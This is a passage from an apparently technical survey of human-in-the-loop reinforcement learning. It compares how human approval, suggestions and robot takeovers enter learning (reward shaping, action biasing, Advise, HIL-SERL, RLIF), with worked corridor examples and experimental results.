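Dividing interventions into changed actions and changed rewards is a simplification of these schemes. Sorted by the quantity that changes, the main families look like this:

| Family | What the person supplies | What changes | When it can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Approval, or a bonus designed in advance | Reward, by addition | Learning time |
| Reward replacement | Approval, or comparisons of behaviour | The whole reward | Learning time |
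| Value shaping | Approval, or rules about values | Q-values | Learning time |
| Policy shaping through parameters (COACH) | Approval | The policy itself | Learning time |
| Policy shaping at the moment of choice (action biasing, control sharing) | Approval, usually stored in a model | The chosen action | Both |
| Decision biasing | A suggested action or a shortlist | The chosen action | Both |
| Blocking and replacing | A veto or a substitute action | The executed action | Both |
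| Changed settings | A new learning rate or amount of exploration | The learning algorithm or how it explores | Mostly learning time |
| Changed environment | An easier starting point or task | States and their consequences | Mostly learning time |

The last column follows from the definition of exploitation time. An agent that no longer updates cannot learn from a reward, but its choices can still be influenced or overridden. The entries for the last two families are less clear-cut. For example, lowering ε also helps an agent that has stopped learning but still explores, and a permanent cover over the pit protects any agent.

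### Advise: treating feedback as evidence about the best action

Turning "no, that's wrong" into a reward requires a number, and it is hard to say whether it should be −1 or −100. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues avoid this conversion in *Policy Shaping* with an algorithm called Advise, which treats each "yes" or "no" as evidence about which action is best in a given state.

It keeps a count for each action, Δ(s,a), which is the number of times the trainer said "yes" to it minus the number of times the trainer said "no". It also needs an estimate of the trainer's accuracy, C, the probability that a label is correct. If each state has exactly one best action, the probability that it is a, judging by the labels alone, is

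π_F(s,a) ∝ C^Δ(s,a) × (1 − C)^D

where D is the sum of Δ(s,j) over all the other actions j. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to": the agent calculates this weight for every action and divides each by their total.

The formula is based on how likely the labels would be if a were the best action. In that case, each "yes" to a would be correct, with probability C, and each "no" to a would be a mistake, with probability 1 − C. For every other action, each "no" would be correct and each "yes" would be a mistake, with the same probabilities. Multiplying these probabilities gives the formula above, apart from a factor that is the same for every action and cancels. A "yes" and a "no" for the same action also cancel, so only the difference between the number of each matters.

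Dividing every weight by (1 − C) raised to the sum of all the counts leaves an even simpler form:

π_F(s,a) ∝ [C / (1 − C)]^Δ(s,a)

With C = 0.8, the term in brackets is 4. Each extra "yes" makes an action four times as likely relative to the others, and each extra "no" makes it a quarter as likely.

The agent then multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience, π_R, and rescales the results:

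π(s,a) ∝ π_R(s,a) × π_F(s,a)

Suppose the agent in M has so far been inclined to turn back, and the trainer has given it five labels, one of them a slip:

| Action in M | Labels | Δ | Weight | π_F | π_R | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2 yes | +2 | 16 | 0.928 | 0.3 | 0.950 |
| left | 1 yes, 2 no | −1 | 0.25 | 0.014 | 0.6 | 0.030 |
| down | none | 0 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.1 | 0.020 |

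The labels raise the probability of going right from 30% to 95%. The labels alone also make going down, which the trainer has never judged, four times as likely as going left.

Griffith and colleagues compute π_R with Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value. Ordinary Q-learning does not supply π_R, because a single Q-value does not show how sure the agent is. In the Bayesian version, the agent samples once from every action's distribution and repeats this many times. An action's π_R is the fraction of repetitions in which its sample is the highest.

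This lets Advise recover from mistakes without a schedule that fades the trainer's influence. Suppose the agent gives right a 99% probability of being the best action and left 0.9%. One mistaken net "yes" for left lowers the combined probability of going right only to about 96%. But five multiply the weight of left by 4⁵ = 1,024, and the agent then goes left about 90% of the time.

The main assumption in Advise is that the trainer knows the right answer and makes only independent slips. A trainer who wrongly believes that left is best will make the same mistake every time, and the algorithm will count the repetition as strong evidence for going left.

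The assumption of a single best action is also artificial. To make it hold in their tests on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, Griffith and colleagues had to subtract 10 from the reward of any other action that was equally good. A program gave the labels. When it labelled every action correctly, Advise learned faster than reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing in both games. When it labelled half the actions with 80% accuracy, Advise still did best in Frogger but did worse than action biasing and reward shaping in Pac-Man.

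Advise was less sensitive to the size of the task. When the researchers enlarged Frogger to more than 33,000 states without changing any settings, Advise helped about as much as before, while the other three methods had almost no effect. Retuning might have restored their effect, but it takes work, whereas Advise needs only an estimate of C. If that estimate is too low, the agent makes too little use of the labels, and at 0.5 it ignores them. An estimate that is too high can lead to a poor policy, particularly when labels are rare.

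Advise does not fit neatly into either group. The trainer labels past actions as right or wrong, and these labels change the probability that the agent will choose those actions again. The method does not change the reward or the Q-values, and the trainer never stops or replaces an action. The stored label counts can keep influencing the agent's choices after learning has stopped, though an agent that still collects new labels is, strictly speaking, still learning.

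### Several trainers of unknown accuracy

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends Advise to a group of trainers whose accuracy is unknown beforehand. The method uses a separate accuracy, C, for each trainer. It starts with the agent's estimate of which actions are best and calculates each C from how often that trainer agrees with the estimate. It then uses the C values to revise the estimate, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

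The weights from different trainers multiply. Suppose one trainer is right 90% of the time and another only 30%. A "yes" from the first multiplies an action's weight by 9. A "yes" from the second multiplies it by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so it counts against the action. If the first says "yes" and the second says "no", the combined factor is 21. Feedback from a trainer who is usually wrong is therefore useful once the algorithm has learned how accurate that trainer is.

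That can take many labels. In the experiments, the algorithm started with an estimate of 90% accuracy for every trainer, weighted as if it had checked 100 of their labels. Even if it could tell exactly which labels were correct, a trainer who was right 30% of the time would have to give 200 labels before their estimated accuracy fell to 50%, and until then their labels would push the agent the wrong way.

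The second addition is a way to choose what to ask. After an episode, the agent calculates the probability p that each action it took was the best one available, and requests labels for the most uncertain cases. Ordinary entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty for a yes-or-no question, is highest at p = 1/2. But an agent that knows nothing about three actions gives each a probability of 1/3. Erskine and colleagues therefore rescale p before calculating the entropy:

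p′ = p / [p + (1 − p)/(N − 1)]

where N is the number of actions. With three actions, p = 1/3 becomes p′ = 1/2, which gives the maximum entropy of 1. The 95% probability of going right in the earlier example becomes 97%, with an entropy of about 0.17, so the agent would be unlikely to ask about it.

In one test, the agent adjusted the insulin doses of simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Five simulated trainers, with accuracies from 30% to 90%, gave feedback about 10% of the time. The researchers measured how much of the training period each patient's blood glucose stayed in the target range:

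| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having any feedback, and choosing which questions to ask added five to eight percentage points. The choice made almost no difference in a taxi game with many acceptable routes. It helped more in mazes where the agent had to pass through particular gaps, because one bad decision could ruin the attempt.

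Estimating the trainers' accuracy can also work less well than assuming the correct value. In Pac-Man, the best result came from an agent that assumed 80% accuracy when that was correct. But agents that assumed 80% did badly when the true figure was much lower, while agents that estimated it did well throughout. All the trainers were programs whose errors matched the model's assumptions, so the experiments do not show how the method performs with a crowd that shares a misconception.

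### One signal, several uses

A person's "no" can be used to lower a reward, a Q-value, the probability of an action or the action's weight in Advise. An instruction can also be turned into a reward, as in 1992, when Clouse and Utgoff gave the agent positive reinforcement for the actions a teacher proposed. Najar and Chetouani argue that methods designed for evaluations would generally work for instructions too, and vice versa. Whether an intervention changes the action or the reward therefore depends on how the engineer uses the person's signal.

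Some systems use one signal in two ways. Griffith and colleagues describe how Thomaz and Breazeal added an "undo" function to negative feedback, so that the agent had to return to the previous state after updating its values. In the corridor, a single press would lower the value of turning left and return the agent to M.

Rosenstein and Barto combined the teacher's action with the agent's. If the agent chose to steer 12 degrees and the teacher chose 4, giving the agent 75% of the weight would produce a steering angle of 10 degrees. The policy update also used the difference between the teacher's action and the agent's usual one, so the teacher affected both the current action and later ones.

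Najar and Chetouani report that people who can only evaluate an agent also use their feedback to suggest what it should do next. Suppose the agent has turned back from M to L, and the trainer presses +1 to encourage it to go right. An agent that treats the press as a reward for its last step raises Q(M,left) to 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81, well above the value of going to the goal, and learns to turn back. When Thomaz and Breazeal gave teachers a separate way to make suggestions, the agents learned significantly better.

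## Experiments that compare the two channels

To compare the channels fairly, an experimenter must keep the person's input the same and vary only where it enters the learning calculation. In 2010 and again in 2012, Knox and Stone did this by connecting a finished model of a trainer's approval, Ĥ, to the same learning algorithm in several ways. Because Ĥ was fixed, they could repeat each test dozens of times without a trainer's fatigue or changes of mind affecting the results. Other researchers have studied what people do when given a reward button, a way to recommend actions, or both.

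### Eight ways to use one model of approval

The 2010 experiment used mountain car, with a reward of −1 for every step until the car reaches the goal. The learner was Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa in which each update also corrects the estimates for earlier steps, with smaller corrections for steps further back. Each method had at least 30 runs of 500 episodes. The approval came from two of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents. One had produced a model of about average quality, and the other the best of the 19.

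| Method | What Ĥ changes | Result compared with Sarsa(λ) alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward shaping | Reward becomes R + wĤ | Better |
| 2. Extra feature | Ĥ becomes one more input to the Q-function | Worse |
| 3. Starting values | Q-values start close to cĤ | Slightly better at best |
| 4. Q augmentation | Q + cĤ replaces Q everywhere | Better |
| 5. Extra action | Agent gets the added option "do what Ĥ prefers" | Better with one model, much worse with the other |
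| 6. Action biasing | Q + wĤ replaces Q only when the agent chooses | Best total reward |
| 7. Control sharing | Ĥ chooses the action with probability p | Close second |
| 8. Potentials | Reward gains c times the change in φ | Little effect |

The weight w and the probability p decrease over successive episodes, while c stays fixed. In method 8, φ(s) is the highest approval that Ĥ predicts for any action in state s.

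Methods 1, 4, 6 and 7 beat Sarsa(λ) both in total reward and over the last 100 episodes, whichever trainer's model they used. When Knox and Stone let Sarsa(λ) run for 1,000 episodes, almost all the methods that had beaten it after 500 were still ahead. The best trainer's model was harder to improve on because an agent that simply followed it already did well. Only action biasing and control sharing earned more total reward than that agent.

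Method 8 was an attempt at potential-based shaping. Its failure suggests that approval shows which action is better in a given state, but not which states are better. If a trainer in the corridor gives +1 for moving right in both cells, then φ is 1 in both L and M. The change in φ between them is 0, so the agent learns nothing from it. The trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about which states are better.

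The results also depended on the starting Q-values. Knox and Stone tried 0, which is optimistic in a task where all returns are negative, and about −120, which is roughly the return of a good policy. Sarsa(λ) alone did best with the optimistic start, but nearly every combination did better with the pessimistic one. With an optimistic start, the agent tries the actions the trainer disliked as soon as the guidance fades. In the corridor, for example, suppose all Q-values in M start at 2, the step size is 1, and the human model steers the agent right. Q(M,right) falls to its true value of 1 while the values of left and down stay at 2, so the agent later tries those actions, including the jump into the pit. If the Q-values start at −1 instead, Q(M,right) rises to 1 and stays above the others.

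With the optimistic start, reward shaping was the only method that consistently improved final performance. So even in the first experiment, methods that changed the choice of action did not always do best.

### Cart pole and the choice of weight

In 2012, Knox and Stone tested the four successful methods again in mountain car and also in a second task, cart pole. In cart pole, the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and earns +1 for each step the pole stays up. One of the researchers trained the approval model for cart pole. To succeed fully, a method had to beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and an agent that only followed Ĥ, in total reward and in reward at the end of the run.

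| Method | Where Ĥ acts | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Choice of action | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | Choice of action | Full success | Full success |
| Q augmentation | Choice and update | Beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures, and Ĥ at the end | Full success, but significantly less reward than the two above |
| Reward shaping | Update | Beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures, and Ĥ at the end | No significant effect |

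These results use the best weight β for each method. An engineer with a new task doesn't know the best value in advance, and searching for it may be impractical. Knox and Stone therefore also compared how each method did at its worst β, how wide the range of helpful values was, and whether any value worked in both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, with neither clearly better than the other, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

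They concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the Q-value update. The extra reward in reward shaping is meant to guide exploration, but it does so only indirectly, by changing what the agent is trying to maximise. Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly and let the agent learn accurate values from whatever happens. They knew this conclusion might seem surprising, since most researchers who wanted to combine human approval with reinforcement learning had proposed reward shaping, which seems natural because approval looks like a reward.

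### The same approval through three routes

Suppose β = 1 and the trainer in the corridor approves of every move right, so Ĥ is 1 for right in both cells and 0 for everything else. Under reward shaping, going from L to the goal is worth 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 2.8. As in the TAMER example, walking back and forth is worth about 5.26, so the agent learns to avoid the goal, although the trainer never approved of turning back.

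Going to the goal becomes the better policy only if β is below about 0.27. The fading weight would eventually fall that low, but it shrinks only when an episode ends. An agent that walks in circles rarely ends an episode, so the weight stays high.

Under action biasing, the same approval does no harm. Once the agent has the correct Q-values, right scores 1 + 1 = 2 in M, left scores 0.81 and down scores −10. The agent goes to the goal, and its Q-values stay accurate.

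Q augmentation adds βĤ both when the agent chooses and when it updates, so the correction in Sarsa becomes

r + γ[Q(s′,a′) + βĤ(s′,a′)] − [Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a)]

In a task small enough for a table of values, the sum Q + βĤ changes exactly as ordinary Sarsa's estimates would if they had started at βĤ. The trainer's opinion is then only a first guess, which the agent replaces as it gains experience.

This makes a wrong opinion less harmful. In the earlier example, a mistaken +1 for turning left from M sent the agent back for 83 episodes under action biasing. Under Q augmentation, left also starts with a score of 1.81, but with a step size of 1, a single visit lowers it to 0.81 and the agent goes right from then on. However, good advice loses its effect just as quickly, which may be one reason Q augmentation came third.

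If the agent stored its Q-values in a table, Q augmentation would also be the same as method 3, which starts the Q-values at cĤ. In mountain car, where each update affects many similar situations, only Q augmentation was consistently better than Sarsa(λ). So how an agent generalises can matter as much as the formula for adding the advice.

### Letting the trainer step in at any time

In all these tests, the human finished training the agent before it began learning from task reward. To let a trainer step in later, Knox and Stone used the weight that rises in situations with recent training and decays elsewhere. One of the researchers was the trainer and used a button to switch training on and off. In mountain car, the researcher trained the agent either for the first 16 episodes or for 12 episodes after it had practised alone for 20. In cart pole, the training lasted either for the first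 12 episodes or for 8 episodes after the first 25. A session lasted about 8 minutes in mountain car and 15 in cart pole.

Both action biasing and control sharing did better than Sarsa(λ). Even in the weakest condition, control sharing with a late start in cart pole, the agent earned almost twice as much reward as Sarsa(λ). Each run needed its own live session, so each condition had only three runs, too few to show statistical significance.

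Agents trained early earned more reward over the whole run than agents trained late. Knox and Stone also tested whether an agent whose trainer arrives late should keep what it has learned or start again from scratch. They left out the first 20 or 25 episodes for the late-trained agents and the same number of final episodes for the early-trained ones. Over the remaining episodes, the late-trained agents earned more in three of four comparisons and about the same in the fourth, although they had received fewer episodes of training. What they had learned before the trainer arrived was therefore worth keeping.

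This experiment did not test reward shaping or Q augmentation. It shows that influencing action selection can work with a live trainer, but not that it works better than changing the reward in that setting.

### When the advice is wrong

The ranking from 2012 is based on two small tasks, one learning algorithm and three approval models, one of them from a researcher. The comparison may also have been unfair to the reward channel. If approval is more like a Q-value than a reward, as Knox and Stone argued for TAMER, adding it to the reward counts later consequences twice. None of the four methods gave the agent a reward based on potentials over states, such as the distance to the goal. Q augmentation came closest, because in small tasks it is equivalent to a scheme by Wiewiora and colleagues that uses potentials over actions. The results are good evidence against adding raw approval to the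 reward, but weaker evidence against shaping in general.

In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) compared the same four methods using Q-learning on cart pole and a small version of Pac-Man with two pieces of food and one ghost. A simulated adviser identified the best action, which received +10, while every other action received −10. The researchers varied how often the adviser gave advice and how often it was right.

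In Pac-Man, an adviser that commented on every step but was right only 55% of the time still helped agents that used action biasing or control sharing. Agents that used reward shaping or Q augmentation did no better than ordinary Q-learning. In cart pole, all four methods performed badly when the adviser was right half the time, and control sharing never converged on a policy. With 51% accuracy, reward shaping did slightly better than Q-learning. Yu and colleagues conclude that when advice is often wrong, action biasing and control sharing, which act on the choice of action, do far worse than reward shaping and Q augmentation.

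Part of the difference between the games is that Pac-Man has four actions and cart pole has two, so an accuracy of 55% is far above chance in Pac-Man but close to chance in cart pole.

The arithmetic also explains why reward shaping can cope with worse advice. At 51% accuracy, the better action in cart pole receives +10 slightly more often than −10, averaging 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 10 = +0.2, while the worse action averages −0.2. An agent that learns slowly can average out the noise and keep this small difference. Under action biasing, each piece of advice gives the recommended action a 20-point advantage over the other for that step. Unless the Q-values differ by more than 20, the agent takes the recommended action, which is the worse one 49% of the time.

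Reward shaping and Q augmentation both did much worse when the researchers raised the human reward from 10 to 100, even though the adviser made few mistakes.

The researchers then repeated the tests with ten volunteers, who each completed five runs of one to one and a half hours and gave advice on about 1% of steps. In Pac-Man, action biasing and control sharing were generally better than the other two methods, as in Knox and Stone's experiments. In cart pole, all four methods were only slightly better than Q-learning. The volunteers' advice in Pac-Man was more useful than the simulated adviser's. The simulated adviser was programmed with only one way of winning and rejected every other, while a person might approve of moving towards the ghost to reach food sooner.

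Yu and colleagues also wrote a program that tried all four methods and favoured whichever had recently earned the most. It did better in Pac-Man than any single method. It picked action biasing far more often than the others for most of the run, but occasionally using reward shaping or Q augmentation seemed to protect it from the volunteers' mistakes.

Using both channels at once does not always help. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares reward shaping, advice given in advance as rules, and the two together in a game with ladders. Without enemies, agents given shaping alone, advice alone, or neither learned policies that matched all three rules used to judge them, but agents given both matched only two. One harmful piece of advice was to go up whenever on a ladder, which sounds reasonable but isn't always right. When the researchers added an enemy, every group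 matched one rule out of four.

### What people do with a reward button

A fixed model of approval leaves out much of what trainers do. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied trainers' behavior with a video game called Sophie's Kitchen. Eighteen people taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake by mixing flour and eggs in a bowl, pouring the batter into a tray and putting the tray in the oven. The task had about 10,000 states, and Sophie learned by Q-learning.

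Players could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse. If they clicked on an object first, the message was about that object, but the learning algorithm treated all rewards alike. According to the instructions, these messages were feedback, and players could not tell Sophie what to do.

Many players still tried to use object rewards to suggest what Sophie should use next. For eight of the players, fewer than half of their object rewards concerned the object Sophie had used last. The researchers also looked for rewards that could only be suggestions. When Sophie stood facing the shelf, praising an empty bowl or tray on it made sense only as a hint to pick it up, because the empty object was not an achievement. Fifteen of the 18 players did this at least once. In interviews, several said that they had used object rewards to guide Sophie's next choice, and some had noticed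 that it "didn't seem to work". Many players stopped using object rewards as the session went on.

Players also preferred praise. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may want to encourage the robot, or may give up on punishment because the robot shows no immediate reaction to it.

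This habit matters if the agent adds human feedback to its reward. In the corridor, if a trainer's feedback averages more than about +0.11 per step, the agent does better by never reaching the goal. Sophie's players gave 0.77 rewards per action on average. If every reward had been +1 or −1, feedback this frequent and this positive would have averaged about +0.30 per action.

The amount of feedback rose over the first three quarters of training. The researchers had expected it to fall, as it had in earlier work. Players said they gave more once they realised it helped. A Q-learning agent benefits most from early rewards, so players gave the least feedback when it would have been most useful. All but one player still taught Sophie the task.

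These findings led Thomaz and Breazeal to give players a separate way to make suggestions, which improved learning. Their follow-up studies tested several modified versions of the game with about 200 people in all. They also added a button just for encouragement. Players who had this button were less likely to use the reward signal to motivate the robot, and their rewards came closer to what the algorithm assumed.

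### Judging an action or recommending one

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared how people use each channel when given only one. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning helped an agent learn the mountain car task. Ten evaluated the agent's last action, adding 1 to its reward or subtracting 1. The other ten recommended accelerating left or right, and the agent obeyed. The researchers explained the best strategy to all the students beforehand. Students had half a second per step to press a key, and could stop when they thought the agent had learned or when they no longer wanted to continue.

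| Measure | Recommending compared with evaluating | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of advice | Almost twice as high | about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Number of steps with advice | More than twice as many | 0.037 |
| Share of steps with advice | Almost twice as high | 0.11 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups were really alike. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05, but Bignold and colleagues set their limit at 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of another of their comparisons, where students who recommended actions felt that the agent followed their advice better. Only two of the four differences, those in accuracy and in the number of steps, are significant by the usual standard.

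The researchers' main explanation for the gap in accuracy is reaction time. The best strategy in mountain car is to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving, so the best action stays the same for many steps. A student who recommends "left" one step late is probably still correct. An evaluation that arrives one step late applies to the next action, and an untrained agent often changes its action, so a student who meant to punish a bad action may punish a good one. This explanation fits the finding that recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes.

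The experiment did not correct for reaction time. TAMER makes this correction by spreading the credit for a key press over several earlier steps, and doing the same here might have narrowed the gap. In a task where the best action changes at every step, a late recommendation would also often be wrong. The amount of information in each signal is unlikely to explain the result, because both groups had just two keys. With eight actions, a recommendation could carry three bits, compared with one for a yes or no.

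All the students who evaluated actions also gave more positive than negative feedback, and on average 66% of their feedback was positive. Before starting, they reported understanding the task better than the other group did, although both groups had heard the same explanation. Evaluating actions may be easier to understand, but in this task people did it less accurately.

An earlier pilot study, *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, compared evaluating an agent with controlling it for whole episodes. Knox, Taylor and Stone had 16 computer science students teach agents both ways in cart pole and mountain car. One agent learned from the student's approval using TAMER, the other imitated the student's demonstrations, and neither received any task reward. Demonstrations gave better results in both tasks, during teaching and when the researchers tested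 the learned policies afterwards.

But the size of the advantage depended on how the experiment was run. A simulated coin toss had assigned 14 of 16 students in cart pole and 9 of 13 in mountain car to give feedback first. When the researchers looked only at the method each student used second, there was almost no difference between the two. After 11 students had finished, the researchers began telling people to give feedback often. The results for feedback then improved, but so did the results for demonstration, which the researchers could not explain. In an earlier experiment with better-prepared trainers and a published list of high scores, TAMER agents had come much closer to the level of the demonstrations.

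Knox and colleagues concluded that it would be naive to call either method superior. Controlling the agent is much like playing a video game, which most of the students had done before, while giving feedback takes some practice. Feedback has advantages that their two tasks barely tested. It needs the same two buttons in every task, and a person can use it to teach a robot arm with too many joints to steer by hand. The trainer can also see what the agent has learned so far.

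### Control and feedback at the same time

A person who can both steer and evaluate has to divide their attention. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, tested this with 13 people and a simulated humanoid robot. The robot's right elbow bent and straightened in a fixed pattern, and the agent had to learn to match it with the left elbow. Participants wore an armband that measured muscle activity, and they flexed their wrist whenever the robot bent its right elbow. With the other hand, they could press keys for reward (+1) or punishment (−0.5), which the program added to the task reward.

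"Control" here means that the person supplied a muscle signal, which the agent observed as part of its state. The person did not replace the agent's actions, and the agent had to learn what to do with the signal, as a powered artificial arm would. The experiment is therefore about the effort of giving two signals, not about which channel is better for teaching.

Each participant completed three conditions: control alone, feedback alone with a simulated muscle signal, and both together. The robot learned the task in all three. Its final error, the quality of the muscle signal and the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between conditions. Individual results suggested that people gave less feedback when they also had to control the robot, and several said it was hard to concentrate on both. People gave less feedback while the elbow was moving and they were busy adjusting their wrist.

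The task may have been too easy to show a difference. The task reward already reflected how far off the agent was, so the agent could learn without human feedback. In earlier work by the same researchers, where the penalty was the same for every error, feedback had improved learning significantly. People also varied widely in how much feedback they gave, with some giving more than 400 signals in a session of about five minutes and others far fewer. Those who gave the most tended to have the better-performing robots.

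### Deep learners and what people would choose

Researchers have since trained much larger learners with live human feedback, but often through only one channel. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on a system called GUIDE, in which a person continuously rates the agent's behaviour between −1 and 1. The system adds these ratings to the task reward, which the agent receives only at the end, and also uses them to train a reward model. When the person leaves, the model's predictions replace the ratings and learning continues. GUIDE thus relies on the method that did worst in Knox and Stone's tests. But it uses a different learner and harder tasks, and was not compared with action biasing, so its results don't show whether their ranking holds.

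*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) compares kinds of human input instead of the two channels. It treats a demonstration as evidence of what the person's reward function favours, and a correction as a sign that the corrected behaviour should earn more reward than the original. Both teach the agent only through a learned reward, so a finding that corrections teach better than ratings would not show that changing an agent's actions is better than changing its reward.

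In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) asked people how they would help a robot learn if nothing restricted them. Thirty-four participants watched videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. The robots were a cleaning robot that used ordinary Q-learning and a robot arm that used a deep learner to push a box of medication across a table. After each video, participants described in their own words how they would help.

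Their 204 answers included rewards and penalties, corrections ("slowing the arm down"), and demonstrations of the whole movement. But people also wanted to give the robot a map or explain the goal, and sometimes they would have left it alone. Neither a reward button nor a takeover can convey a map. Hilpert and colleagues chose videos because people in live experiments adapt their teaching to the system's limits, as Sophie's players did when they gave up on object rewards. The answers therefore show what people would like to do, but not whether it would help the robot learn.

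## Robot takeovers that change both the action and the reward

When a person takes over a robot during training, the training program can record both what the person did and when they stepped in. The person's actions show a way out of the situation. The takeover itself suggests that the robot had just done something wrong, and the program can turn that into a penalty without anyone pressing a reward button. One takeover can therefore change both the action and the reward. Recent robot systems differ in which of these two signals they use and how much they rely on it.

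### A takeover in HIL-SERL

Several of these systems build on HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. An operator watches a robot arm practise and can take over at any time with a SpaceMouse, a small controller that the hand can push, pull and twist. Training has five steps:

1. The operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns from these to recognise success in the camera images. From then on it supplies the reward, which is positive when the robot completes the task and otherwise zero.
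2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The program stores these steps in a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot starts to practise. The program stores each step the robot takes on its own in a second buffer, the RL buffer.
4. When the operator takes over, their action replaces the robot's. The program stores these steps in both buffers.
5. Meanwhile, the learner draws half of each training batch from each buffer and updates the Q-values and the policy.

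The equal split gives takeovers extra weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 3,000 steps and the RL buffer 15,000, a step from the demonstration buffer is five times as likely to enter a batch as one from the RL buffer. A takeover step is in both buffers, so the learner uses it six times as often as a step the robot took alone.

In HIL-SERL, a takeover changes the robot's actions but not its reward, so the learner treats it as ordinary experience in which someone else chose the actions. As with *SHaRe-RL*, specific corrections work best, and operators step in less as the robot improves. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these make the Q-values too high and training unstable. This is likely because the operator's success raises the estimated value of every situation along the way, including ones the robot cannot yet get out of alone.

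The tasks included pressing a memory card into its slot, assembling parts of a shelf, and using two arms to fit a timing belt over pulleys. After training, the robot worked alone and succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. Most tasks needed 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt needed six. For comparison, the researchers trained imitation learners, most of them with HG-DAgger, a method that only copies the operator's corrections. With a similar number of takeovers, the imitation learners succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average and took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 seconds for the robot trained with reinforcement learning.

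To see how much the takeovers contributed, the researchers removed them in three tasks and gave the robot 200 demonstrations instead. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for assembling a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. Takeovers therefore seem to matter most in tasks that need constant small adjustments. In another task, the robot used a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower. The motion was too fast for a person to correct, so the robot reached 100% success through demonstrations and practice alone.

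### Treating the takeover itself as a penalty

People often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver in a self-driving car might brake hard just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn not to get so close.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a person's decision to take over as the robot's only source of reward. The last step before a takeover gets −1 and every other step gets 0, so the robot receives no reward for the task itself. It also learns from the steps the person controlled, but it does not have to imitate them, so it can learn even when the corrections are poor.

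In 2021, Jingda Wu and colleagues had already used both signals to train a simulated car. When a human driver stepped in, the driver's steering replaced the agent's and the agent received a penalty.

RLIF assumes that people are more likely to step in after a bad action. In simulation, a program took the person's place. It stepped in with a probability of about 95% if its own action was better than the robot's by more than a margin δ, and about 5% otherwise. The comparison used a separate value function, so the program could judge the robot well even if its own control was poor.

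Luo, Dong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one:

loss ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

V* is the return of the best policy, V_ref is the return of the policy the person judges the robot against, and V_exp is the return of the person's own control. ε is the share of steps on which the learned policy departs from these policies, with earlier steps counting for more. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two differences, good judgement can make up for clumsy control. The proof also assumes that the person would not step in if the robot did the task their way.

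The corridor illustrates the second term. Suppose δ is 0.19 and the person judges by the best policy, so the first term is 0. Turning left from M is exactly 0.19 worse than going right, so the person doesn't step in. An agent that walks back and forth between L and M then gets no penalties, apart from those for mistaken takeovers. It departs from the best policy only in M, which accounts for 47.4% of its discounted steps. The limit is 0.19 × 0.474 / 0.1 = 0.9, which is exactly what the agent loses by never reaching the goal. If δ were slightly smaller, the person would also step in when the agent turned left, and walking back and forth would be penalized.

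The simulations tested how well RLIF does when the corrections are poor. In this table, a score of 100 matches a reference expert, and the second column shows the score of the program that made the corrections.

| Task | Corrector's own score | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |
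| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |

The robots became far better than the programs that corrected them. They did much worse when the programs stepped in at random times, so much of the useful information was in the timing of the interventions. But in these tests, the programs that controlled the robots poorly still had a good value function for judging when to step in. Making that value function less accurate made the learned policies worse.

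They also tried RLIF with a person and a real robot arm. After 20 minutes, the arm could fit a peg into a hole every time, with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It learned to unfold a cloth and succeeded 95% of the time.

One weakness is that the penalty goes to the last action the robot carried out. This makes sense if the person reacts to what the robot has just done. But if the person in the corridor sees that the agent is about to go down and takes over in M, the −1 goes to the move from L to M, which was correct.

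### A penalty that fades with distance

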